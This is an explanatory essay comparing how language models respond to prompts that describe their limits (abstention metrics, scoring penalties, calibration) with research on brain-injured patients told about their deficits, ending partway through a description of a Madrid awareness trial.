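# Why telling a model its limits may fail to change its behavior

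## What does telling a model its limits mean, and how is success measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They are useful but often wrong, and their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones. Developers often know roughly where a model makes errors, so they describe the weakness in its instructions and hope it will hold back on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Sometimes this works, but sometimes the model answers as before or holds back on the wrong questions. Clinicians who treat brain injury see a similar problem in some patients, who can describe a deficit accurately and then act as though they did not have it.

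### Prompts and weights

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of self-knowledge in language models, tested sixteen models with 3 billion to 671 billion weights.

Training sets a model's weights, usually in the stages that *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes. Developers begin with a base model that only predicts the next piece of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen examples, to follow instructions, and adjust it again to suit human preferences. More recently, they have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, the model attempts a math problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. Each of these stages makes a lasting change to the weights.

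A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and the model processes it along with the user's messages. It does not change the model's weights, so removing it leaves the model as it was before. The AI company Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps and, according to its *system prompts*, uses them to supply current information, such as the date, and to encourage certain behaviors.

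Simon Willison, a programmer, compared the prompts for two versions of Claude. In the prompt for version 4.6, Anthropic included a sentence saying that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Without that sentence, the model would deny it, because its training data ended too early but did cover Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Version 4.7 had reliable knowledge up to January 2026, and Anthropic dropped the sentence.

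So a prompt can substantially change what a model says without changing the model itself. This is easy with a fact about the presidency, because when a user asks who is president, the answer is in the prompt. It is harder with a fact about the model's own limits, which has to change how the model responds to a question about, say, medieval trade law, even though the question doesn't mention the limit.

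### A caution, a record and a rule

"Telling a model its limits" covers at least three different things, and people often run them together.

One way to tell a model its limits is to give it a general caution that it may be wrong and should take care. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. The prompt urged the model to "be very careful", warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry". (Every question did have a correct answer.) This caution would suit any model and gives no information about the particular one being tested. Anthropic's older prompts for Claude 3 models directed a general caution to the user instead. The model was still to answer questions on very obscure topics, but then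 remind the user that it might "hallucinate", or produce a plausible falsehood.

A record is a fact about the model's own performance, such as "you fail at 60% of tasks of this kind". Wang measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and factual knowledge. In a later experiment, the models did tasks that each combined two domains, and in one condition they first received their own earlier scores. In the next condition, Wang added an instruction about how to act on the scores. Separating the scores from the instruction matters because a record alone does not specify how to act on it.

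A model can also be given a rule for when to answer, such as abstaining unless it is 75% sure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose adding such a rule to ordinary test questions. It begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is a stated threshold, and then gives the penalty for a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues also used a rule in the last phase of their experiment. The model had to pick an answer, rate its confidence, and then decline to answer if the rating fell below a threshold, which the researchers varied.

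Developers mix these freely. One paragraph of the prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains both a limit specific to that model, whose knowledge is reliable only to the end of June 2026, and a rule that when the model has no real basis for a name or figure, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The limit gives a date but no failure rate. The rule gives no number either, so the model still has to decide what counts as a real basis. When a prompt like this works or fails, it is hard to know whether the limit or the rule was responsible.

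### What counts as holding back

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer or to act. The simplest case is saying "I don't know", but asking for a missing fact or handing a task to a person or a tool also counts. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes a partial form, in which the model says it cannot answer and then guesses. Partial abstentions are hard to score because graders may disagree about whether an answer with a disclaimer at the end counts as abstaining.

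Wen and colleagues also distinguish three reasons for a model to abstain: the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may be harmful. Refusals to avoid harm have little to do with a model's limits. The other two reasons are easy to confuse, but an experiment measures different things depending on which one it tests.

Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains, but papers differ on which cases those are. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly use defective questions, such as one that gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Nobody could answer that, however much they knew. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions with a verifiable answer, so abstention is called for whenever the model being tested would have been wrong. High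 recall on defective questions is evidence that a model can recognize a flaw in the question, but only questions with a verifiable answer test whether it can recognize its own limits.

A model that never answers anything has perfect recall, so success measures also need to count false abstention, which is abstaining on something the model could have handled. When Zong and colleagues told a small Llama model from Meta to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions. It withheld every answer that would have been wrong, but also more than 99% of those that would have been right.

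### A worked example

Kirichenko and colleagues found that prompts can sharply raise the number of abstentions, but the number is nearly uninformative by itself. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

Under prompt A, the model skips 30 questions at random. On average, it would have answered 18 of those correctly and 12 incorrectly, which leaves 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. 60% of the answers it still gives are correct, the same as before.

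Under prompt B, the model also skips 30 questions, but this time it would have missed 25 of them and got 5 right. That leaves 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 79% of its answers are correct.

The two prompts produce equal amounts of abstention, so the abstention rate alone does not distinguish them. Abstention recall is 30% (12 out of 40) under A and 62.5% (25 out of 40) under B, while the rate of false abstention is 30% under A and about 8% under B. Zong and colleagues subtract the false abstention rate from recall to distinguish targeted abstention from indiscriminate abstention. The result is 0 for prompt A and about 0.54 for prompt B, where 1 would be perfect. The model acts on a limit only under B, since prompt A just makes it abstain more often whether or not it should.

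In a real experiment, nobody knows which skipped questions the model would have answered wrongly. Zong and colleagues therefore require the model to give a best guess after each abstention. This method is sensible but imperfect, because a guess made under a second prompt may differ from the answer the model would have given under the first.

### When answering pays

Whether 15 wrong answers are acceptable depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues account for this with a penalty in the score. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1.

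Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0. Multiply through by (1 − t) and the condition becomes p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. So t is the break-even confidence: the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

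More generally, if a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns g, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, exceeds (b + g)/(a + b). One of Wang's prompts gives 3 points for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for skipping, so the threshold is 50%. In the main scheme that Zong and colleagues tested, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

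Here are the scores for the worked example, with a model that skips everything added for comparison.

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Score at t = 0 (no penalty) | Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Prompt A | 42 | 28 | 30 | 42 | 14 | −42 | −210 |
| Prompt B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 40 | 10 | −80 |
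| Skip everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, both prompts lower the model's score. Most benchmarks grade this way, which Kalai and colleagues blame for rewarding guesswork. At t = 0.75, prompt B turns a loss of 60 into a gain of 10. Prompt A also improves on no prompt, by 18 points, even though it doesn't make the model skip the questions it is more likely to get wrong. The model loses an average of 0.6 points per answer at that penalty, so skipping 30 questions at random would save about 18 points, and skipping all 100 would save 60. A better score after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognized its limits, and testing for that requires looking at which questions it skipped.

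The derivation also helps explain why the different ways of telling a model its limits are not interchangeable. To decide well, a model needs an estimate of p and a value for t. A record provides evidence about p, while a rule sets t. A general caution does neither, and at most suggests that t is higher than usual.

### Confidence, and what it is for

Giving a model both its record and a rule may not be enough. If the model in the example is told that it gets 60% of such questions right and should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, but has nothing else to go on, it should skip every question. To behave as it does under prompt B, it must be able to tell which questions it is more likely to get right.

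Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, so about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to separate the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, whatever its overall level of confidence. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate at all. If it instead reported 99% on every question it gets right and 95% on every question it gets wrong, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Under a 75% rule, it would then answer all 100 questions and score −60.

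Kumaran and colleagues measure calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration, they group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For discrimination, they use the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Rescaling the models' confidence to improve calibration left discrimination unchanged, because it preserved the order of the answers. Telling a model its overall failure rate in a prompt won't improve discrimination either if it only lowers every estimate without changing their order. Scores for each domain could help more, since they at least separate the strong domains from the weak ones.

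A model whose estimates are both calibrated and discriminating still has to use them. In their 1990 work on human memory, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished monitoring, which is judging one's own state or chances, from control, which is letting that judgment decide what one does. A student who senses that she hasn't absorbed a chapter is monitoring. If she rereads it for that reason, she is exercising control.

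People can easily mistake a model's repetition of its stated limits for monitoring or control. A model with "you fail at 40% of these questions" in its instructions can repeat that figure whenever someone asks. This is not control, and it is barely monitoring, because the figure came from the prompt and the model would repeat it just as readily if it were false.

Random skipping like that in prompt A could come from a failure of either. The model's confidence may have been the same on every question, leaving it no way to choose better. Or its confidence may have been lower on the 40 questions it would miss, but this didn't affect what it skipped. Kumaran and colleagues can tell these cases apart because they first had each model answer every question with no option to abstain and recorded its confidence, then presented the same questions with abstention allowed. If the earlier confidence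 separates right answers from wrong ones but the abstentions don't depend on it, the fault lies in control.

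## What happens when brain-injured patients are told about their deficits?

Brain damage can take away an ability and leave the patient unaware of the loss. In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski described stroke patients who were paralyzed on one side of the body and did not know it. He called the condition anosognosia, from Greek words for "without knowledge of illness". Doctors now use the term for unawareness of any deficit that brain damage causes, including blindness and memory loss.

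*Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) collects many of the early cases. A typical patient who is asked to lift both arms lifts only the healthy one and maintains that the other went up too. In a case reported by her doctor in 1924, a woman accurately described her stroke, including falling and being unable to get up, but remarked that it was curious, "as if I had been paralysed". She was paralyzed, and she remained unaware of it until she died 20 days later. A 76-year-old patient knew that her memory was very poor and that she couldn't move her left arm, but denied that anything was wrong with her left leg.

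Brain-injured patients may deny a deficit or explain it away despite evidence that looks decisive to everyone else. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a historical review, reports that patients who try and fail to move a paralyzed limb often still deny the problem or say that they moved. *Visuospatial Neglect* reports that some patients, when asked how they missed every target on the left side of a page, answer that they were tired or that the task was boring. These answers are confabulations, false explanations that the patient sincerely believes.

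### Unawareness and denial

Much of the research on telling patients about their deficits concerns traumatic brain injury, which is brain damage from a blow such as a fall or car crash. Survivors often have lasting trouble with memory, attention or judgment, and many underestimate these problems without denying them altogether. Clinicians call this broader, often partial failure impaired self-awareness. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, define it as a failure to experience a disturbance in one's higher mental functions because the injury has damaged the brain regions those functions depend on. They consider it clinically significant when it leads to choices that harm the patient's everyday life, such as refusing treatment.

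Denial can look like impaired self-awareness, but it is a psychological defense. The patient has some sense of the problem and pushes it away because it is frightening. Prigatano and Sherer describe different reactions when a clinician points out a deficit. A patient with impaired self-awareness tends to seem puzzled or indifferent. A patient in denial is more likely to get angry, call the tests unfair, or concede a memory problem but insist that it doesn't affect his work.

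Some evidence suggests that unawareness and denial are different conditions. In a Dutch study of 78 patients that Prigatano and Sherer cite, clinicians rated each patient for both. Unawareness ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with how long the patient's confusion and amnesia had lasted, a measure of injury severity, while denial ratings had a correlation of only 0.08. This fits the view that brain damage causes unawareness directly, though severity accounted for only about 14% of the variation in unawareness ratings.

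Denial and unawareness of a deficit often occur together and are hard to tell apart. *Clinician reports of self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Mamman, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined the charts of 67 patients at a Canadian rehabilitation center. One man told his doctor that he had adjusted his own blood sugar for years and could manage it at home. He then failed to get a reading from a glucose meter and refused when the nurse asked him to try again. Mamman and colleagues interpret this as avoidance and denial, but a man who believed he was competent might also refuse to repeat a test he thought was pointless.

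The recommended treatments for impaired self-awareness and denial are nearly opposite. For impaired self-awareness, Prigatano and Sherer advise giving patients tasks that bring out the deficit, so they can compare the result with what they expected. For denial, they advise against exposing the deficit and suggest dealing with the distress behind the denial before discussing the patient's limits. The same feedback could therefore help one patient and alienate another, and a study that mixed the two kinds of patient could find little effect on average.

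### How common is it?

Estimates of how many patients have impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury vary widely. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 30–50% for moderate to severe injuries, based on a systematic review of 95 studies. It also cites estimates that 76–97% have at least some impairment of self-awareness early on, typically within the first year. Psychiatric Times' *Changes in Self-Awareness Following Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) gives a figure of 40–80%. Prigatano and Sherer's estimate is lower, at 20–25%, but they count only clinically significant cases.

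The share of brain-injured patients classed as having impaired self-awareness depends heavily on the cutoff researchers choose. On the Patient Competency Rating Scale, one of the most common measures, the patient rates 30 everyday abilities from 1 to 5, a relative rates the patient on the same items, and the researcher subtracts the relative's total from the patient's. If a man gives himself 120 points and his wife gives him 110, the gap is 10. In a Spanish study, 40% of patients had a gap of at least 5 points, as this man does. A later study required a gap of 20 points and classed 20% of its patients as impaired. The samples also differed, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. The method also assumes that the relative's ratings are accurate, which isn't always true.

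Estimates for stroke also vary. *Visuospatial Neglect* puts anosognosia at about 10% of acute stroke patients, while *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites studies that found unawareness of paralysis in 33–58%. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since unawareness of paralysis can clear up within three months. Impaired self-awareness after a brain injury can last much longer, for more than five years or even for life, according to *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability*.

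### Knowing about a deficit and noticing it

In 1989 Crosson and colleagues proposed that awareness has three levels, arranged as a pyramid. Intellectual awareness, at the base, is knowing that one has a deficit and understanding what it implies. Emergent awareness, in the middle, is recognizing a problem while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness, at the top, is expecting the problem before it happens.

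A man whose memory is poor after a car crash has intellectual awareness if he can say that he forgets things and that this makes shopping difficult. He has emergent awareness if he realizes in the supermarket that he has forgotten what he came for. He has anticipatory awareness if he writes a list before he leaves home because he expects to forget.

In Crosson's model, each level requires the ones below it, which gives therapists a reason to start at the base by teaching patients about their injuries. But reaching the base doesn't guarantee that the higher levels will follow. A patient who never gets beyond it could describe his memory problem accurately and still go shopping without a list.

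Toglia and Kirk (2000) objected that a hierarchy misses much of the complexity of awareness. They distinguished the knowledge a person has before a task from the awareness that arises during it, and argued that both depend on the person's beliefs, the demands of the task and the setting. On this view, a patient might catch her mistakes while cooking a familiar dish at home but miss them while following a new recipe in a hospital kitchen. It would therefore make little sense to assess her level of awareness without considering the task and the setting.

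The models differ most on whether someone can notice a mistake without already knowing about the deficit behind it. Crosson's pyramid rules this out, but Toglia and Kirk's model allows it. If Toglia and Kirk are right, a therapist can help a patient catch errors during a task without first persuading him that he has a memory problem.

Emergent and anticipatory awareness together are called online awareness. In a 2013 study that Sigala and colleagues cite, Hoerold and colleagues found that frontal lobe damage impaired patients' ability to notice their own errors during a task. How well patients noticed errors was not significantly correlated with their general knowledge of their own abilities.

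The lack of a significant correlation is some evidence against a strict pyramid, in which people who know little about their deficits should also have little online awareness. It doesn't refute the pyramid, because the link may have been too weak for the study to detect.

Sigala and colleagues report that people who miss their own errors on cognitive tasks often underestimate their limitations in everyday life, though not always. The two problems are probably related, but not closely enough for a clinician to infer one from the other.

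### How a patient can recite a deficit and not act on it

Agnew and Morris proposed a model in 1998, originally for Alzheimer's disease, that helps explain why people may not act on what they know. As Sigala and colleagues describe it, each person has a store of knowledge about her own abilities. As she does something, a comparison process compares her performance with what the store would predict. If the two don't match, she becomes aware of it, and her memory then updates the store.

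Brain-injured patients can fail to learn about their deficits in at least two ways. In executive anosognosia, the comparison process fails, so the patient never registers that she did worse than she expected. In mnemonic anosognosia, she does register it, but the memory doesn't last, and she approaches the next task as confidently as before. Either failure could leave her with what Mograbi and colleagues call a "petrified self", a picture of her abilities that no longer changes with experience.

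Suppose a therapist tells a patient with executive anosognosia that her memory is poor. On this model, the therapist has added an entry to the store, but the comparison process is still broken. If the patient retains the entry, she can repeat it whenever someone asks about her memory, because the question prompts her to look it up. But when she loses her place in a recipe, there is no question to prompt her. She has to notice the lapse herself, connect it with what the therapist said and stop what she was about to do. These steps depend on abilities such as attention and inhibition, which brain injuries often damage.

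Some patients acknowledge their deficits but don't consistently act on that knowledge. As an example of intact self-awareness, Mamman and colleagues cite a chart in which a speech therapist wrote that a 24-year-old man was "aware of speech difficulties and can also state strategies" but did not use them consistently. Sigala and colleagues describe a patient who agrees that he shouldn't drive, while his family reports that he keeps asking for the car keys. They cite Bivona and Villalobos's proposal to treat what patients say they would do as one kind of anticipatory awareness, and to credit patients with the "real" kind only if someone else confirms that they do it.

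These examples fit the model but don't show that it is the right explanation, since both patients may have acted for reasons that people without brain injuries also have. The young man may have found the strategies tiring or embarrassing. The other patient may want to drive so much that he ignores what he knows, or he may have told the clinician what he thought the clinician wanted to hear.

*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* describes the reverse case, in which patients deny that they are paralyzed but act in ways that show some knowledge of it. A patient's statements therefore do not reliably predict his behavior, whether he admits the deficit or not.

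### What happens when therapists say it outright

Traditional rehabilitation relies on teaching patients about their injury and giving them direct feedback on their errors. Bieman-Copland and Dywan (2000), in *Achieving rehabilitative gains in anosognosia after TBI*, argue that this is often ineffective and may backfire. A patient who is challenged has to defend her position, so she confabulates a more elaborate explanation and holds it more firmly.

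In one case study, a 28-year-old woman had profound anosognosia after a severe injury that involved the right frontal lobe. Her therapists used behavioral techniques to reduce specific problem behaviors, but they mainly focused on building trusting relationships with her and avoiding confrontation. Her inappropriate behavior declined markedly, and she returned to living in the community with support. The case is good evidence that a patient can improve without confrontation, but much weaker evidence that confrontation would have failed, because nobody gave a similar patient the traditional, confrontational treatment for comparison.

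Prigatano and Sherer similarly write, from long clinical experience, that no one ever "talks a patient out of" impaired self-awareness, and that trying to can irritate the patient and the family and cause conflict among the staff. Their selective review combines published studies with expert opinion, and they did not grade the studies for quality.

These accounts are also in some tension. Prigatano and Sherer regard arguing back as a sign of denial and expect patients who are simply unaware to be puzzled or indifferent. By that standard, patients who defend themselves with ever more elaborate explanations may be partly in denial. If so, the backlash that Bieman-Copland and Dywan warn about might be common only among patients who feel threatened.

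An article in *Psychiatric Times* takes a more optimistic view of talking to patients. It recommends verbal feedback for all three of Crosson's levels, usually as part of a routine in which the patient predicts how well he will do, attempts the task and then compares the result with his prediction. That way he doesn't have to take the therapist's word for how well he did. The author, who works for a rehabilitation company, also warns against confrontation and against relying only on criticism, so he disagrees with Bieman-Copland and Dywan less than it first appears.

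Prigatano and Sherer warn about trying to talk patients out of their unawareness, but they also acknowledge that verbal and video feedback has helped some patients.

### Better performance without better awareness

A few small studies suggest that treatment can improve patients' behavior without changing how they see themselves.

*Awareness intervention* (Sohlberg et al., 1998) followed three people with brain damage for nine months. Caregivers chose behaviors that they thought would indicate awareness, and the researchers tracked these alongside ratings by the patients and the caregivers. Changes in the behaviors were unrelated to changes in either set of ratings. This is more surprising for the caregivers, who had chosen the behaviors themselves. Many studies judge awareness treatments entirely by such ratings, so they could miss changes in behavior or report improvements when behavior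 hasn't changed. Three people are too few to say how often this happens.

Toglia and colleagues (2011) worked with a 29-year-old woman who had a moderate brain injury. Lidström Holmqvist, Matérne and colleagues (2026) summarize the case in *Content and Outcome of Non-Pharmacological Rehabilitation for Women with Traumatic Brain Injury*. In nine 75-minute sessions over five weeks, she practiced using a checklist for multistep everyday activities. Before and after each activity, she and the therapist discussed what might be difficult and what she could do about it. She got better at practical tasks and used the checklist in different situations, but her general awareness of her deficits did not change. An earlier study of four people by the same group had similar results, though they varied between patients.

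A checklist can help even if the patient doesn't believe she needs it, because she can follow each step without realizing that she would have skipped one. But the woman's awareness may still have mattered to these results. Her answers to a general questionnaire about her abilities could have stayed the same while she became better at spotting trouble during particular tasks, which Toglia and Kirk's model allows for.

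Prigatano and Sherer describe a more extreme case, a 55-year-old electrician who fell from a ladder and severely injured both frontal lobes. He believed he could go back to his trade, but his doctors told him it wasn't safe, and his wife told him to listen to them. He trusted her judgment, took a non-technical volunteer job and remained productive for many years, though his unawareness was severe and persistent. The doctors' warning changed his behavior without ever changing his belief. It worked because he trusted his wife, which no measure of self-awareness would have detected.

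### Does awareness training often fail?

There is too little research to give a confident failure rate. A literature search published in late 2013 found only 25 treatment studies for unawareness after acquired brain injury, including stroke. Sixteen were uncontrolled or described single cases. The other nine were more rigorous: two were randomized trials, and most of the rest were carefully designed experiments on single patients. Five of the nine reported improved awareness, with effects ranging from questionable to large. The patients who improved already had some knowledge of their impairments, and there was too little evidence to recommend any treatment for people with severe, long-lasting unawareness.

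With five successes out of nine, it's wrong to say that awareness training usually fails, though "often" is defensible. Most of the treatments combined education with several kinds of feedback, so the results don't show how well education or verbal feedback works alone. The case against simply telling patients about their deficits still rests heavily on clinical experience.

More recent assessments are more favorable to feedback. Sigala and colleagues report that INCOG 2.0, a set of clinical guidelines from 2023, gives its highest evidence grade to structured feedback for improving self-awareness, particularly video feedback. Randomized trials have compared video with verbal feedback. The highest grade requires at least one meta-analysis, systematic review or adequately large randomized trial, so a treatment can receive it even when there are few studies. In a 2025 review of treatment soon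 after traumatic brain injury, Eliav and colleagues also favored feedback combined with an analysis of the patient's performance, but they rated the evidence as low in quality and too mixed for firm recommendations.

Telling patients about their deficits can fail for different reasons. Some never believe what they hear. The electrician, for example, continued to think he could do his old job. Others seem to accept it at first but later revert. Sigala and colleagues cite research in which people with brain injuries regulated themselves accurately in the moment, then went back to their old beliefs about how well they perform. They may have forgotten what they learned, or remembered it without revising those beliefs. Still others, like the patient who asks for his car keys, appear to believe what they were told but don't act on it.

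A good study of awareness training would therefore need to check at least whether patients accept the information, whether they still remember it weeks later, and whether someone else sees them act on it. Ordinary clinical records rarely allow this. In the charts Mamman and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% of patients had received any formal assessment of self-awareness.

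## Which treatments change what patients do?

Clinical experience suggests that telling patients about their deficits achieves little by itself, but researchers need trials to compare how similar patients do when they receive something else. Few such trials exist, and most are small. *Feedback interventions for impaired self-awareness following brain injury*, a 2011 systematic review, found only three randomized trials of treatments that included feedback, with 62 patients in total. The main awareness trials since then have had 54 to 64 patients each.

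A treatment can change a patient's awareness, his performance on tasks he has practiced, or his performance on tasks he hasn't. Success at one has been a poor predictor of success at the others.

### Better awareness or better performance

In 2006 Cheng and Man tested a program that combined education with practice in 21 patients with moderate to severe traumatic brain injuries. One group had two individual sessions a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Therapists taught these patients about their deficits and had them set goals for practical tasks, then judge their results against those goals. The control group received conventional rehabilitation. A committee of the US National Academies, which reviewed the trial in 2011, reports that awareness improved significantly more in the program group. The two groups did not differ in everyday functioning.

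Goverover and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 2007. Their 20 patients all practiced the same everyday tasks in six 45-minute sessions over about three weeks. Half also predicted how well they would do, assessed themselves afterwards, heard the therapist's feedback and kept a journal about the experience. These patients improved more than the other half, the control group, in the quality of their everyday performance and in self-regulation, which means managing one's own difficulties during a task. But they did not become significantly better than the control group at judging their performance on particular tasks, and their general awareness of their deficits did not improve more either.

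The difference may come from how patients spent their time in each program. Cheng and Man taught patients about their deficits, then measured awareness with an interview, which mostly tests what a patient can say. Goverover and colleagues had patients stop before each task and think about what might go wrong, which could make patients more careful without changing their opinion of themselves. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because a trial with about ten patients in each group will miss anything but a very large effect. For the same reason, a finding of no difference in either trial is weak evidence that the treatment did nothing.

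Neither trial gives much reason to expect wider benefits. The committee found no evidence that the patients' awareness had improved beyond the kinds of task they had been judging themselves on, and neither team checked whether the gains lasted.

### Telling and showing

The best test of verbal feedback comes from Schmidt, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Student Prize-Winning Abstracts 2013*. They had 54 patients with impaired self-awareness prepare a meal on four occasions. One group watched a video of themselves cooking and discussed it with a therapist, another received only the therapist's verbal feedback, and a third had only the experience of cooking to learn from. Assessors who did not know the patients' groups counted the errors.

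Patients who received video and verbal feedback reduced their errors by 19.7 more than those who received verbal feedback alone (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 30.1), and by 12.4 more than those who cooked without feedback (1.8 to 23.0). Patients who received verbal feedback alone therefore improved by about 7 errors less than those who received none. This gives good reason to doubt that verbal feedback alone helped much, but it doesn't show that it made patients worse, because both comparisons are so uncertain that the 7-error gap could easily be due to chance.

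The advantage of video lasted after treatment ended. *Maintenance of treatment effects of an occupation-based intervention with video feedback* (2015) describes a follow-up of 32 of the patients, eight to ten weeks after their last session. The video group still made 20.6 fewer errors than the verbal group and 14.4 fewer than the experience group. Seeing their own mistakes did not make the patients more distressed, either at the end of treatment or at the follow-up.

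Schmidt and colleagues measured online awareness by counting errors, reasoning that a patient who notices a mistake coming will avoid or correct it. The trial therefore can't show whether awareness and performance changed separately. A patient could also make fewer errors because the video helped him learn the recipe. Since everyone who watched a video also discussed it with a therapist, the trial shows the value of adding video to discussion, but not the effect of video alone.

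Video has had a more dramatic effect on unawareness of paralysis, though in very few people. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues described a woman with severe anosognosia after a stroke who became aware of her paralysis immediately and permanently after watching a video of herself. They suggested that the video helped because she saw herself from the outside and wasn't trying to move at the same time. In 2015 Besharati and colleagues tried video replay with two more patients and reported that their awareness improved too.

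Unawareness of paralysis often clears up without treatment, which is a serious problem for any study without a control group. Spontaneous recovery is a less convincing explanation when the change comes within minutes of watching a video. Selective publication is a greater worry, since a striking recovery is more likely to reach a journal than a case in which the video had no effect. These studies also concerned patients' awareness of paralysis, and someone who now admits that she can't move her leg may still try to get out of bed.

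### Letting patients make mistakes

The video trial tested only whether patients got better at cooking the meal they had practiced. *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) also tested whether patients got better at other things. The researchers randomly assigned 54 adults with severe injuries to one of two treatments, each with eight weekly 90-minute sessions in the patient's home. All patients learned to cook a stir-fry in the first four sessions, then worked on activities related to their own goals, such as running errands in a shopping center.

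In the error-based treatment, the therapist first made mistakes while cooking the meal and had the patient catch them. When it was the patient's turn to cook, he predicted what might go wrong at each step and planned how to deal with it. If he made a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds for him to notice. If he didn't, she asked a general question, such as whether he could stop and check his progress, and only then gave a specific hint. Afterwards the patient reviewed his own performance, and in the fourth session he watched a video of the third. The therapist gradually withdrew the prompts.

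In the errorless treatment, which aimed to build a habit, the therapist demonstrated each action and the patient copied it. She guided him verbally or physically to prevent mistakes, and if he made one, she immediately showed him the correct action and had him repeat it.

To test for transfer, the researchers asked patients to bake a chocolate cake and make an omelet in their own kitchens, without help. Patients averaged about 48 errors before treatment. Afterwards, adjusted for starting scores and education, the average was 36 in the error-based group and 43 in the errorless group. The difference of about 6 errors is statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to nearly 12, so the real advantage could be trivial.

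Awareness also improved more in the error-based group. These patients rated themselves about 6 points higher than their caregivers did, compared with 10 points in the errorless group. Caregivers rated the error-based group's competence 4 points higher than the errorless group's, on a scale from 30 to 150.

The gains did not extend to a very different task. The two groups did about equally well at planning a route around a zoo on a map while following a set of rules. The error-based group also did not do significantly better in independence, work or relationships. By six months, the differences in awareness and competence had disappeared, partly because the errorless group had caught up. Its gap with caregivers had shrunk to about 6 points, while the error-based group's had grown to 7. The researchers didn't repeat the cooking test, so it isn't known whether the error-based group's advantage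 in cooking lasted.

Ownsworth and colleagues calculated that they needed 123 patients but recruited fewer than half that number. They also compared the groups on ten outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the awareness and competence results are less certain than the cooking result, which they had named in advance as the main one. Still, their study is the strongest evidence that training patients to notice their own errors can help with a task they haven't practiced, if it resembles the one they practiced.

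Smaller studies of strategy training also show some transfer. In a trial by Levine and colleagues (2000), 30 patients had a single session of either physical skills training or Goal Management Training, which teaches people to break a goal into steps and check their progress. Errors fell more in the Goal Management group, including on a task that the training hadn't covered. That group also did some tasks more slowly, perhaps because they were checking their work. Dawson and colleagues (2009) taught three adults a similar routine. Ratings by the patients and people close to them improved for seven of nine goals the patients had worked on and four of seven they hadn't. The National Academies committee, which reviewed Levine's trial, objected that studies like it did not show that patients would keep using such strategies on their own in daily life.

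### Programs that include education

Simple verbal education fails, but education may still help as part of a larger program. The best evidence for this is *Efficacy of an intervention programme for rehabilitation of awareness of deficit* (2017), in which Villalobos, Bilbao and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients at a residential center in Madrid to an awareness program or to ordinary rehabilitation workshops. About half had had a stroke and a third a traumatic injury.

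The program consisted of eight group sessions over a month, and each patient kept a notebook. A neuropsychologist began with a talk on the brain and its functions. Patients considered which functions they had trouble with, then compared their impressions with their own brain scans and test reports. Later sessions covered what is required for everyday activities such as driving, working and living alone, and each patient discussed with the group the areas he was least aware of.

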